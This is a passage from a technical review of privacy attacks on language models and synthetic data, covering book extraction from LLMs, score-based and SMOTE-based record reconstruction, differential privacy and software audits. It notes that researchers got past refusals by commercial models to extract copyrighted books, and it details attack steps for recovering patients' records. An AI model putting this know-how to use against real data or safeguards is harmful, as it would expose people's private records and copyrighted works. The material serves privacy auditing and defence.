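Small differences in the probability of each token lead to very large differences in extraction risk. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if the model has at least a 0.1% chance of generating it, which requires a typical token probability of about 87%.

An attacker who needs 1,000 samples also has to pick out the one correct continuation from 999 wrong ones, and nothing marks it. Beam search, which follows several of the most likely continuations in parallel, can be more efficient than sampling. Cooper and colleagues mention later work in which it often produced a near-copy of such a passage in one attempt.

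### From short passages to whole books

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier results. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and others showed that language models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. By 2023 the standard test was to prompt a model with 50 tokens from a training text and check whether it produced the next 50 exactly. Model developers now use this test in their release reports. It works badly on chat assistants, which tend to answer a prompt rather than continue it. But in 2023 Milad Nasr and others obtained training text from ChatGPT with prompts that contained none of that text. The longest exact passage was slightly over 4,000 characters.

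Those studies mostly reported averages over random passages, which can hide severe memorization of particular documents. Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models with public parameters, checking a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection containing these books were extractable. Yet the model had memorized almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*.

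The next table shows the share of a book's text that lies in at least one suffix with the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of books.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, p at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, p at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
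| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

All three models had trained on both books. Using beam search and prompted with only the first few words of the first chapter, Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book. The copy's similarity to the original was 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

The result of a test also depends on how much of the original the tester supplies. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* could be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. A developer who tests only short prefixes can therefore wrongly conclude that a model retains little of a document.

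Cooper and colleagues checked that the method doesn't report memorization where there is none. In a novel published after Llama 3.1's training, they found nothing extractable except the copyright notice and popular quotations. Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, completed passages in only four small areas of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. These included quotations from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which the model had probably seen elsewhere. Extraction shows that a model memorized a passage, but not which document the passage came from.

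These rates don't apply to patient records, because a clinic letter may appear only once in a hospital's files, whereas people quote famous novels all over the internet. Still, an outsider may be able to guess how a letter begins, since hospitals use templates. Ronaghi and colleagues recovered long passages of patients' notes using only the details on an appointment reminder, though much of the text was standard wording.

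### Exact and approximate rates

Exact matching also undercounts extraction. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) counts a 50-token continuation as near-verbatim if at most five token insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn it into the original. When prompted with the opening of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact suffix and at least a 71.6% chance of producing a near-verbatim version. The standard test would have recorded no extraction, because the model's single most likely continuation differed slightly from the original.

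Calculating this chance exactly is impractical, because more than a trillion continuations differ from a suffix by two substitutions or fewer. Estimating it by sampling could take about 100,000 samples per passage. The 2026 paper uses a form of beam search that keeps the 20 most likely partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the near-verbatim ones it finds. The total is a lower bound on the chance, and finding it takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

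For OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, the shares of 10,000 Wikipedia passages extracted were:

| Test | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Single most likely continuation | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Chance of at least 0.1% when sampling | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The rates stayed near zero on passages written after the model's training. The highest figure is four times the lowest only because the definition of extraction differs, since the model and the passages are the same.

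For some passages, the probability of an exact copy is zero because the sampling method allows only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, and at least one token of the original is not among them. Llama 2 70B could still produce near-verbatim copies of 1,289 such passages from *The Great Gatsby*. In one case, it had a 77.7% chance of writing a copy that differed only by a space after a dash.

### Commercial models

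Companies that sell access to language models train them to refuse requests for copyrighted text and may also filter the output. Ahmed and colleagues tested four such models in August and September 2025. They supplied only the beginning of a book, usually a sentence or two, then repeatedly asked the model to continue. To avoid counting chance similarities, they used near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in order within matching passages of at least 100 words. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

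| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest matching passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok complied with the first request, while the researchers had to get past refusals by Claude and GPT-4.1. They used different settings for each model and warn against using the figures to rank them. *Harry Potter* was unusually easy to extract. For most of the 13 books tested, recall was 10% or less, although Claude reproduced more than 94% of four books. None of the models could continue a novel published in July 2025, after their training.

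GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, but it may still have memorized the rest. Similarly, a release may not be private even if a membership attack on it fails.

When GPT-4.1 continued the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, its recall was zero, but it retold a scene from the book in new words, with the same characters. Ahmed and colleagues did not count this as extraction or study it systematically. A similar retelling of a patient's record could reveal as much as a copy, as with the coach-crash letter.

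All of these experiments require someone to query the model. A hospital that releases only a fixed set of synthetic letters prevents extraction by prefix, because the recipient cannot give the model the start of a letter to complete. The remaining attacks apply to tables, and some of them need only the released file.

### Recovering rows from the privacy scores

Ganev and De Cristofaro built two attacks that use the distance-test scores to learn about the training data. The attacker generates synthetic tables, edits them and submits them for scoring.

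DifferenceAttack needs only two requests for the identical match share (IMS), the share of synthetic rows that exactly match a training row. Suppose an attacker has a person's complete record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The attacker generates a table of 1,000 rows and gets an IMS of 0, then adds the person's record to the table and requests the score again. If it is still 0, the record was not in the training data. If it is now 1/1,001, the record was there, unless another person has exactly the same values. If the software hides the scores of tables that fail, a change from pass to fail also indicates that the record was there.

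The attack can also recover a missing value. If an attacker knows everything about a patient except which of eight diagnoses they have, the attacker can submit one version of the record for each diagnosis. The version that raises the IMS is the true one.

Ganev and De Cristofaro tested DifferenceAttack on one outlier against five generators. It had an AUC of 1.00 against all five and took less than a second. Conventional membership attacks on the same outlier had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.95, and some ran for more than 100 hours.

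ReconSyn is more ambitious, because the attacker doesn't start with anyone's record. The aim is to recover outliers in the training data:

1. Generate a large synthetic table, group similar rows together, and pick out the smallest isolated groups, where outliers are likely to be.
2. Generate many more tables, keep the rows that fall in those groups, and use the scores to find each row's distance to its closest training row. A distance of 0 means the attacker has recovered a training record.
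3. Take the rows that came close and correct them one column at a time until the distance is 0.

The scores describe whole tables, but the attacker can use them to work out the distance of a single row. Suppose the software reports an average distance, and the attacker submits one row together with 100 copies of a common row known to be at distance 1. If the average is 103/101, the first row is at distance 3.

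For the last step, suppose a row with 15 columns differs from a real person's record in two of them. The attacker changes one column at a time. Changing any of the 13 correct columns raises the distance from 2 to 3, while changing a wrong one does not, so the attacker learns which two columns to fix. The attacker then tries the possible values in those columns until the row matches the record.

Ganev and De Cristofaro used up to 1,000 rounds of generation for most datasets. The next table gives the share of outliers they recovered from generators trained without differential privacy on Adult, a US census extract, and on Census, a dataset about twice as large. MST is a statistical model that preserves relations between pairs of columns, and DPGAN is a neural generator.

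| Generator | Adult, after step 2 | Adult, after step 3 | Census, after step 2 | Census, after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes | 44% | 95% | 54% | 98% |
| MST | 5% | 90% | 84% | 99% |
| DPGAN | 2% | 78% | 15% | 82% |
| PATE-GAN | 2% | 81% | 37% | 83% |
| CTGAN | 0% | 80% | 74% | 90% |

Across all five datasets, the attack recovered 78% to 100% of outliers, and all the recovered records were real. For images of handwritten digits, step 2 recovered nothing, but step 3 still found at least 80% when matches off by one pixel counted as successes.

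Much of this leakage comes from the scores, not the synthetic rows. Ganev and De Cristofaro showed this by attacking generators that could hardly have memorized anyone. Their attack recovered 95% of the outliers from the bell-curve program, which had never used the training data. It also recovered about 79% of all training rows in a reduced version of the Adult dataset from two simple generators, one that drew each column separately and one that combined values at random. Access to the scores can also undo the formal guarantee of a generator trained with differential privacy.

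ReconSyn is therefore strong evidence against letting people query the scores repeatedly, but much weaker evidence against a single static release. Ganev and De Cristofaro also tested a static release, giving the attacker one synthetic table with one set of scores. On the reduced Adult table, which has only about 100,000 possible rows, the attacker recovered 8% to 17% of outliers, but only 13% to 32% of the guesses were right. On the other datasets, the attacker recovered none.

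Limiting the number of requests would stop ReconSyn but not DifferenceAttack, which needs only two. Reporting only pass or fail would help more, although Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that a determined attacker could still find rows that match a training record in at least 95% of their values.

### Lines that meet at a real patient

SMOTE places each synthetic patient on a straight line between two real ones. *SMOTE and Mirrors* (Ganev, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReconSMOTE, an attack that uses this to recover real records from a single synthetic table. The attacker needs no scores, no access to the generator and no real records.

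Suppose a synthetic table contains these nine patients, described by age and blood pressure:

| Line | Synthetic patients (age, blood pressure) | Equation of the line |
|---|---|---|
| A | (53, 126), (55, 130), (58, 136) | pressure = 20 + 2 × age |
| B | (51, 118), (52, 116), (53, 114) | pressure = 220 − 2 × age |
| C | (47, 123), (48, 122), (49, 121) | pressure = 170 − age |

All three lines pass through (50, 120), so a real patient is 50 years old with a blood pressure of 120, even though no synthetic patient has either value. With two columns, any two lines that aren't parallel cross somewhere, so the attack accepts a point only if at least three lines meet there. With many columns of precise measurements, unrelated lines almost never meet.

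Ganev and colleagues prove that the attack recovers only real records if every column is continuous, no three real records lie on one line, and SMOTE chooses among at least three neighbours. They tested the attack on eight datasets where SMOTE had added synthetic rows to a rare class until it was as large as the common one. Precision, the share of recovered records that were real, was 1.00 on every dataset. Recall, the share of the rare class that the attack recovered, averaged 0.85.

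Recall is higher for rarer classes, because balancing a smaller class takes more synthetic rows per real one. If the common class is r times as large and SMOTE uses k neighbours, each pairing of a patient with a neighbour produces (r − 1)/k synthetic rows on average. With k = 5 and r = 8.6, the average is 1.5, and only about 20% of the pairings produce the three rows needed to identify a line. With r = 26, the average is 5, and about 88% of them do. Measured recall was 0.43 at r = 8.6 and 1.00 on all four datasets where r was 26 or more. For the stroke patients in the Korean cohort that Kim and colleagues studied, r would be about 120. If a hospital balanced such a table with SMOTE and released the synthetic rows, the stroke patients' numerical values would probably be recoverable.

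With k = 2, recall fell to 0.52, but precision stayed perfect. For tables that mix numbers and categories, Ganev and colleagues ignored the categories, so the attack recovered only the numerical part of each record. They do not expect the attack to work on variants of SMOTE that place new points within a region instead of along a line.

Distance checks gave little warning. On the same synthetic data, a linkage test based on the distance to the closest record (DCR) was right only 16% of the time on average, and its results varied widely. Several papers on diffusion models have used SMOTE as a baseline and presented a larger DCR than SMOTE's as evidence of privacy. This comparison does not show that a generator is safe, because SMOTE reveals whole records.

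### Avatar with two neighbours

ReconSMOTE works best when a few patients produce many synthetic rows. Avatar normally produces one row for each patient, so three rows seldom fall on the same line. But with k = 2, every avatar lies on a line between two real patients. Lautraite and colleagues adapted ReconSMOTE to this case in 2026.

Their version also draws lines through pairs of avatars that lie close together, since these probably come from the same two patients. It keeps the points where lines cross near existing avatars. Many of these points are wrong, because two avatars are weaker evidence of a line than three in a row. A filter then keeps the points found most often, because a real patient can be a neighbour in several pairs.

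| Data | Original ReconSMOTE | Adapted attack, before filtering | Adapted attack, after filtering | Recall after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 449 patients | 19 correct, 95% precision | 141 correct, 9% precision | 122 correct, 80% precision | 27% |
| HIV trial, 2,139 patients | none | 17 correct, 3% precision | 10 correct, 4.5% precision | 0.5% |
| Housing, 20,640 records | none | 129 correct, 2.6% precision | 17 correct, 6% precision | 0.1% |

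A record counts as correct if its average error per column is at most 0.01 for the breast cancer data, 0.5 for the HIV trial and 0.1 for housing. Lautraite and colleagues checked that almost no two real records were this close to each other.

The attack is a serious threat to the breast cancer patients and a minor one to the others. On the HIV trial, about 95% of the filtered candidates are wrong, and an attacker could not easily pick out the ten correct ones. Results were similar for SMOTE with k = 10 and one synthetic row per real record, where the adapted attack recovered 115 breast cancer patients with 72% precision after filtering, but only five patients from the HIV trial.

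On the breast cancer data, Avatar's own privacy measure, the hidden rate, was 97.77% with k = 2, slightly higher than with the default of k = 10. Yet the attack could reconstruct more than a quarter of the patients with k = 2.

The two published multiple sclerosis datasets were also generated with k = 2. Lautraite and colleagues report no attack on them, and the large differences between their three test datasets make it hard to predict how many of those patients' records someone could reconstruct. They did not release the attack code, because copies of published patient data cannot all be recalled.

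## Differential privacy and what its guarantee covers

Differential privacy sets an upper bound on how much a release leaks, while attacks give only a lower bound. The data owner adds randomness to the computation that fits the generator, and a proof shows that this limits what any attacker can learn from one record, even with methods nobody has invented yet.

### The definition

Let M be a randomized procedure, such as fitting a generator to a table and drawing 1,000 rows from it. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs:

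P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. Both datasets are fixed, so the probability P comes from the random choices inside M. S can be any group of outputs, for example all synthetic tables that contain the value "Iceland". The number ε (epsilon), known as the privacy budget, limits how many times more probable an output can become when one record changes. The factor e^ε is 1 when ε is 0, about 2.7 when ε is 1, and about 22,000 when ε is 10. The number δ (delta) allows a small extra probability. Ganev and De Cristofaro, for example, set it to one divided by the number of records. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so it limits how much less probable an output can become.

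IndHist, the generator that only counts values, fails this definition. When the hospital's one Icelandic patient is in the training data, 63% of IndHist's releases contain "Iceland", and without her none do. The inequality becomes 0.63 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, which holds only if δ is at least 0.63, whatever the value of ε.

### A limit on the procedure

The definition of differential privacy compares probabilities over all the outputs a procedure could produce. A single file has no such probabilities, so nobody can determine ε from a synthetic dataset alone.

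A program that never opens the hospital's files and picks each value at random from a published list has an ε of 0. If the lists allow 100,000 different rows, a release of 10,000 rows still has about a 10% chance of containing a particular patient's exact record. The match reveals nothing, because it is equally likely whether or not the patient was in the hospital's data.

A generator with a similarity filter never releases a copy of a training row, but the row's absence can reveal that it was in the training data. Suppose a certain row would appear in 10% of releases if the person it describes were not in the training data. If that person is in the data, the filter deletes the row every time. The inequality then requires 0.10 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, so δ must be at least 0.10, and the procedure is not differentially private for any reasonable δ.

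The guarantee has two properties that similarity checks lack. First, anything computed from the output without going back to the real records stays within the same limit, so a hospital that fits its generator privately can let customers draw as many synthetic letters as they like. Second, privacy budgets add up. If the hospital uses the same records for two private procedures, each with ε = 1, the total ε is at most 2. *Tabular Data Synthesis with Differential Privacy* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes accounting methods that give smaller totals when a procedure has many steps.

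### The limit on membership attacks

A membership attack is a rule that answers "member" for some releases and "non-member" for the rest. Let S be the set of releases for which it answers "member", let D contain the target record, and let D′ be the same data without it. Then P(M(D) ∈ S) is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR) and P(M(D′) ∈ S) is its false-positive rate (FPR), so the definition becomes:

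TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The derivation assumes nothing about how the attack works or what else the attacker knows. *That which we call private* (2019) uses this bound to show that the gap between the two rates is at most 1 − e^(−ε), plus a small term for δ. At ε = 1, the first term is about 63 percentage points.

Applying the definition to the "non-member" answers, with D and D′ swapped, gives a second limit: 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ. When δ is negligible, the two inequalities together cap the AUC at e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

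| ε | Highest possible TPR at a 1% FPR | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.95 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.993 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 0.999 |

In the city where 1,000 of 100,000 residents are in the training data, an attacker who wrongly flags 99 residents as being in the data can correctly flag at most about three at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 3. At ε = 10, the guarantee no longer rules out an almost perfect attack, though such an attack may not exist.

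### Where the noise goes

Private generators for tables often add noise to counts. Adding or removing one patient changes one count by 1 in each of IndHist's ten columns. To keep the total ε at 1, the hospital can allot 0.1 to each column, which requires noise with a standard deviation of about 14 on every count. The count for a value that 200 patients share stays roughly right, while the noise hides the single Icelandic patient. The list of possible birthplaces has to come from outside the data, because otherwise the presence of "Iceland" on it would reveal her. PrivBayes and MST also add noise to counts, but for combinations of columns, known as marginals.

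Neural networks have no counts to blur, so developers add the noise during training:

1. For each record in a small batch, compute the gradient, the change in the network's parameters that would most improve its result on that record.
2. Scale down any gradient longer than a fixed length C until its length is C.
3. Add up the gradients, and add random noise in proportion to C.
4. Update the parameters with the noisy average.

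A letter about a coach crash may cause a large update to the model because nothing else in the data resembles it. Scaling down the update limits the letter's influence, and the noise hides what remains. In a generator made of two competing networks, only the network that sees real rows needs this treatment, because the other learns solely from that network's feedback.

### One row, one note or one person

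The guarantee depends on what counts as a neighbouring dataset. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two common definitions. In the first, one dataset becomes the other by adding or removing one record, and in the second by replacing one. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so a generator with ε = 1 under the first definition may have an ε of up to 2 under the second.

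The gap is wider when one person has many records. Wu and colleagues' generator protects each hospital note individually. If it had ε = 1 per note, the proven limit for a patient with ten notes would be ε = 10, the last row of the table above.

Differential privacy gives little protection, at any privacy level, to information that many records share. Ganev and De Cristofaro give the example of a company's internal names and terms, which a private generator may reproduce because removing any one record hardly affects them. The guarantee also does not prevent inferences from population patterns, such as the income guesses that Golob and colleagues made from Synthpop's output.

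### Errors in the software

A privacy proof covers an algorithm, but the program that implements it may differ. Auditors check the program by attacking it and using the results to calculate a lower bound on ε. If an attack reaches a certain TPR and FPR, ε must be at least ln((TPR − δ) / FPR). For example, if an attack finds 90% of members at a 5% FPR and δ is negligible, ε is at least about 2.9, even if the documentation lists a lower value. Auditors use cautious estimates of both rates to allow for chance.

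Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024), in *What do you want from theory alone?*, audited six programs that implement PrivBayes, MST or DPWGAN, a neural generator. They trained 10,000 generators per experiment and found several kinds of fault:

| What the software did | Where | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Read the possible categories from the real data | Four of the six programs | Attacks with an AUC of 0.95 or more |
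| Reused one random seed | DPWGAN in the Synthcity library | No randomness at all |
| Used the exact number of records to decide when to stop training | DPWGAN entry to a US government competition | Measured ε of 35.8 with a claimed ε of 0.1 |
| Added too little noise | An old PrivBayes version in DataSynthesizer | Measured ε of 2.03 with a claimed ε of 1 |

The first fault exposes people like the Icelandic patient. The stopping fault appeared only with an unusual batch size and a small ε, and experts who reviewed that program for the competition did not notice it.

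Annamalai and colleagues also tried an attack based on the distance from the target to the closest synthetic row. In 24 experiments it exposed 7 violations, while an attack that counts matching rows exposed 16. In the 9 cases the distance attack missed, its AUC was about 0.5 and the counting attack's was at least 0.95.

Even the better attack on synthetic data can miss a lot of leakage. With MST at ε = 4 and specially constructed datasets, it detected none (a measured ε of 0.00), whereas an attack with access to the model measured an ε of 3.10, close to the proven limit of 4.

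PATE-GAN has fared worse. It divides the training data among several "teacher" networks, which vote on whether a row looks real. A "student" network learns from the votes after the software has added noise, and the generator learns only from the student. In *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) tested six public versions, three of them released by some of the method's inventors. All six leaked more than their claimed ε of 1, and the auditors traced 19 violations to specific lines of code. Two versions had no teachers, so a single network saw all the data. Another miscalculated the noise because it used the wrong Python symbol for exponents. The auditors reported the faults in June 2024, and nobody had fixed any of them by February 2025.

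Cebere and colleagues look for such faults without mounting an attack. Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records the result of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset, reusing the recorded results at those steps. Everything computed from those results should be the same in both runs, so a difference means the program used real records without adding noise. The tool also checks whether one record can change the input to a noisy step by more than the program assumes. Cebere and colleagues found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries, and the true number is probably higher because they stopped at the first fault in each program.

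### Exact scores beside a private generator

A correct private generator loses its guarantee if other software publishes exact results from the same records. Some vendors offer private training together with similarity scores. Ganev and De Cristofaro ran ReconSyn, their attack on such scores, against PrivBayes, MST, DPGAN and PATE-GAN on the reduced Adult table. They trained each generator at ε = 0.1, at ε = 1 and without noise. The attack recovered more than 95% of the targeted outliers in every case.

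The definition of differential privacy explains why the privacy budget made no difference. In DifferenceAttack, the attacker adds a person's record to 1,000 synthetic rows, and the identical match share rises from 0 to 1/1,001 only if that person was in the training data. Changing one real record can therefore change the probability of seeing 1/1,001 from 0 to 1, which violates differential privacy for every ε.

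Adding noise to the scores would fix this, but every request would use some of the privacy budget, so the owner would eventually have to stop answering. The same problem arises if a developer draws datasets from a private generator until one passes a distance test. The real records then help decide which dataset outsiders see, and the stated ε does not account for that choice.

### Large budgets

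Developers often choose budgets well above 1 because larger budgets make the data more useful. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, warns against treating a large ε as proof of danger. In a classic survey method, respondents toss coins and give their true answer to a yes-or-no question 75% of the time, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. If the question is instead which of 3,790 emoji they prefer, respondents give their true answer less than 0.1% of the time at the same ε. Giving it 75% of the time would require an ε of about 9.3.

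Cyffers concludes that ε is hard to interpret because privacy risk in general is hard to estimate, and that this is a poor reason to switch to a measure without any guarantee. That is fair, but the emoji example is reassuring only where the attacker must choose among many answers. Membership is a yes-or-no question, so the table above applies. At ε = 10, any confidence a data owner has must come mainly from testing.

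*Aim High, Stay Private* (Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues, 2025) relied on such a test. The researchers used AIM, a generator based on noisy marginals, to publish synthetic data about the sleep and stress of roughly 600 first-year students at the University of Vermont, who had worn health-tracking rings and answered weekly surveys. They made versions with ε from 1 to 100 and recommend ε = 5.

The researchers tested their attack only at ε = 10, on eight records, because it required generating data repeatedly, which took a lot of computing. The attack measured the distance from each record to the closest synthetic row. It did about as well as guessing, so they concluded that ε = 10 gives effective protection and that ε = 5 is therefore fairly conservative.

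This is weak evidence, because the same type of attack scored about 0.5 on the leaking generators that Annamalai and colleagues tested. The researchers also picked the eight records because they could link them between two of the study's own datasets, not because those records were the most exposed. Nothing suggests that the published data leak, but a count-based attack on the most unusual students would have been a much stronger test.

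The students answered the surveys every week, and Ghasemizade and colleagues do not say whether ε covers one weekly row or all of a student's data. If it covers one row, the proven limit on ε for a student with ten rows is 50 at the recommended setting.

### An audit of private synthetic text

Sun and colleagues published a much larger audit in September 2026. It covered four text collections, including hospital discharge summaries and EU legal documents, and three generators. The first adds noise to the gradients while fine-tuning a language model, the second prompts a model and uses noisy statistics to steer it towards the private texts, and the third adds a noisy vector to a model's internal activity. The privacy budgets were ε = 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and there was also a version without noise. The attackers tried their 32 similarity measures as signals of membership on each release, and targeted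 unusual records.

Without noise, attacks on the fine-tuned model found 34% to 61% of these members at a false-positive rate of 5% on three of the four collections. With noise, the best AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.65 in most settings, and the attacks found at most 18% of members at the same false-positive rate. The average AUC for this generator dropped from 0.80 to 0.59. The other two generators scored near 0.6 with or without noise.

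Sun and colleagues read the remaining AUC of 0.55 to 0.65 as leakage that differential privacy does not remove. But they picked the best signal after seeing the results, which may explain much of the excess over 0.5. Each setting had 100 releases, about half of them made with the target record. With that few releases, a useless signal's AUC would typically differ from 0.5 by roughly 0.05, and the best of 32 independent useless signals would reach about 0.6 by chance.

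The results for financial news point the same way. The best AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.65 as ε fell from 4 to 0.5, although a smaller ε should reduce real leakage. At ε = 0.5, the attack found 16% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%. The guarantee allows at most about 14%, even if ε is doubled because the test replaces a record. Either the generator is faulty or, more probably, the measurement is a little too high.

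The audit also found that a tenth of the records accounted for about 40% of the remaining leakage, and up to 72% in some settings. Sun and colleagues compare this with the 10% that an even spread would give, but noise alone would also produce an uneven spread. Each setting had only 19 to 36 records with a usable score, so a tenth of them is two to four records, and most had been members in only one or two releases. If the scores of 28 records were pure bell-curve noise, the top three would hold about 44% of the positive total. Noise would also fit two of their other findings, that different records scored highest in different settings and that no property of a record, such as its length or unusual wording, reliably predicted its score.

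A test that compared unusual and ordinary records with the same non-members gives better evidence that protection is uneven. On social media posts about drug side effects, with ε = 4, the attack's AUC was 0.13 higher for unusual records (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.24). At a false-positive rate of 5%, the attack found 7% of the unusual members and 3% of the ordinary ones, so it could identify hardly anyone with confidence. Larger tests would be more conclusive, but 100 releases for a single setting took up to 30 hours on one graphics processor.

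### The cost in accuracy

Noise that hides one person also obscures the patterns researchers want. Cyffers cites image classifiers that correctly label about 90% of test photographs without differential privacy and 39.2% with ε = 8, and says private language models are about five years behind ordinary ones. Developers can reduce this loss of performance by starting from a model trained on public data and using the private records only for fine-tuning. But if a private record also appears in the public data, the noise added during fine-tuning does not protect it.

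The Vermont study shows how the loss can affect research. One analysis predicted students' stress from their survey answers, with accuracy measured by R², where 1 is a perfect prediction. Another used a smaller table of ring data to estimate how much a student's stress score changes with each hour of sleep above their own average.

| Data | R² of the stress prediction | Change in stress per extra hour of sleep |
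|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.71 | −0.90 |
| ε = 1 | 0.39 | +0.13 |
| ε = 2 | 0.61 | −0.03 |
| ε = 5 | 0.68 | −0.32 |
| ε = 10 | 0.69 | −0.21 |
| ε = 20 | 0.64 | −0.94 |
| ε = 100 | 0.73 | −0.68 |

At the recommended ε of 5, predictions were nearly as good as with real data, but the estimated effect of sleep was about a third of its real size. At ε = 1 it had the wrong sign. The figures do not improve steadily because each comes from a single noisy dataset.

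A fixed amount of noise distorts results for small groups more than for large ones. Ganev and colleagues saw this when they tried to reproduce PATE-GAN's published accuracy at ε = 1. In a credit card dataset, classifiers had to detect a class that made up only 0.17% of records. The original paper reported an average AUC of 0.87 for classifiers trained on the synthetic data, but four of the six public versions of PATE-GAN scored 0.50 to 0.52, and the best reached 0.74. The inventors' first program matched the published figure only when it was given the exact number of real records in each class, which it used without adding noise.

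## What similarity checks are good for, and cheaper tests of leakage

Differential privacy requires noise that can erase the patterns researchers need, so many data owners will keep publishing synthetic data without it. They then have to test for leakage, and similarity checks are the easiest tests to run.

### Failures that similarity checks catch

Similarity checks work best on exact copies. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) describes a way to test privacy measures on such copies, using a "leaky" release. The tester splits the real records into a training set, a control set and a third set that stands in for the synthetic release, then adds some training records to the third set. A good privacy measure should rise steadily with the share of training records added and reach its maximum when the release contains all of them.

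*ReMIA* contains a similar experiment with the version of DCR that counts the training records lying closer to the synthetic data than to the holdout set. Suppose a release contains copies of a fraction p of the training records. Every copied record is closer to the release, and so are about half of the others by chance:

share = p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

The most accurate possible membership attack, which calls a person a member if their exact record is in the release, is right in the same proportion of cases. In the experiment, DCR tracked this proportion as closely as the attacks did. But when the researchers added random noise to real records instead of copying them exactly, DCR performed poorly and a shadow-generator attack did best.

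This test detects exact copies only if there are fairly many of them. With 1,000 training records, chance alone typically moves the share by about 1.6 percentage points. For a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the share would have to reach about 55%, which would take copies of roughly 100 patients. With 100,000 records, it would take copies of about 1,000 patients. Counting exact matches would find even one copy, so it is worth running both checks. However, Massoli and Spagnuolo warn that finding no exact matches does not establish privacy.

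Simple checks like these also expose faulty software. *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care* (Nanevski, Mohebi and colleagues, 2026) dropped one generator, TabPFGen, because most of its output was two rows repeated. The checking program needs testing too. *CoRTeC* (2026) reports DCR and exact matches alongside four membership attacks, and includes a control that treats 900 real training rows as synthetic. It also compares the synthetic rows with equal numbers of training and test rows, because a larger set would contain closer matches by chance.

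### How much a pass is worth

A test result changes the odds that a generator leaks according to Bayes' rule:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if it leaks) / P(pass if it doesn't)

The results in *ReMIA* give rough values for these probabilities. Of the 19 combinations of dataset and generator in which the shadow-generator attack found leakage, DCR flagged three and passed the other 16 (84%). It also passed both combinations in which the attack found no leakage.

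| | DCR passes | DCR flags |
|---|---|---|
| Attack finds leakage | 16 | 3 |
| Attack finds none | 2 | 0 |

The ratio for a pass is 0.84/1.00, or 0.84. A developer who thought a generator had a 50% chance of leaking should lower that to 46% after a pass. If the starting figure is 90%, about the proportion of leaking combinations in this experiment, a pass lowers it to 88%.

Two harmless combinations are too few to estimate a pass rate, but the true rate can't be higher than the 100% observed, and a lower one would make a pass even less informative. The 84% is also uncertain. With only 19 combinations, the true rate could be as low as about 60%, in which case a pass would reduce a 50% chance of leakage to 38%. In most of the combinations Yao and colleagues tested, every dataset passed, so the developer would learn nothing from a pass in those cases.

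A failed check can be much more informative. All three flagged combinations had average shares of 57% or more, which a harmless generator would produce less than once in 1,000 tries if the records behaved independently. The ratio for such a failure is 0.16/0.001, or about 160, which raises a 50% chance of leakage to over 99%. After such a failure, a developer should inspect the closest rows and look for a program fault or overfitting.

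This depends on a low false-alarm rate, which the usual 5th-percentile rule doesn't have. The same calculation applies to any test, including a membership attack. A pass is stronger evidence against leakage if the test usually catches generators that leak.

### The cost of a full attack

Shadow-generator attacks catch far more leakage, but they need a separate set of generators for each person, so Meeus and colleagues estimated in 2023 that running them on a dataset of 1,000 people could take up to 250 days.

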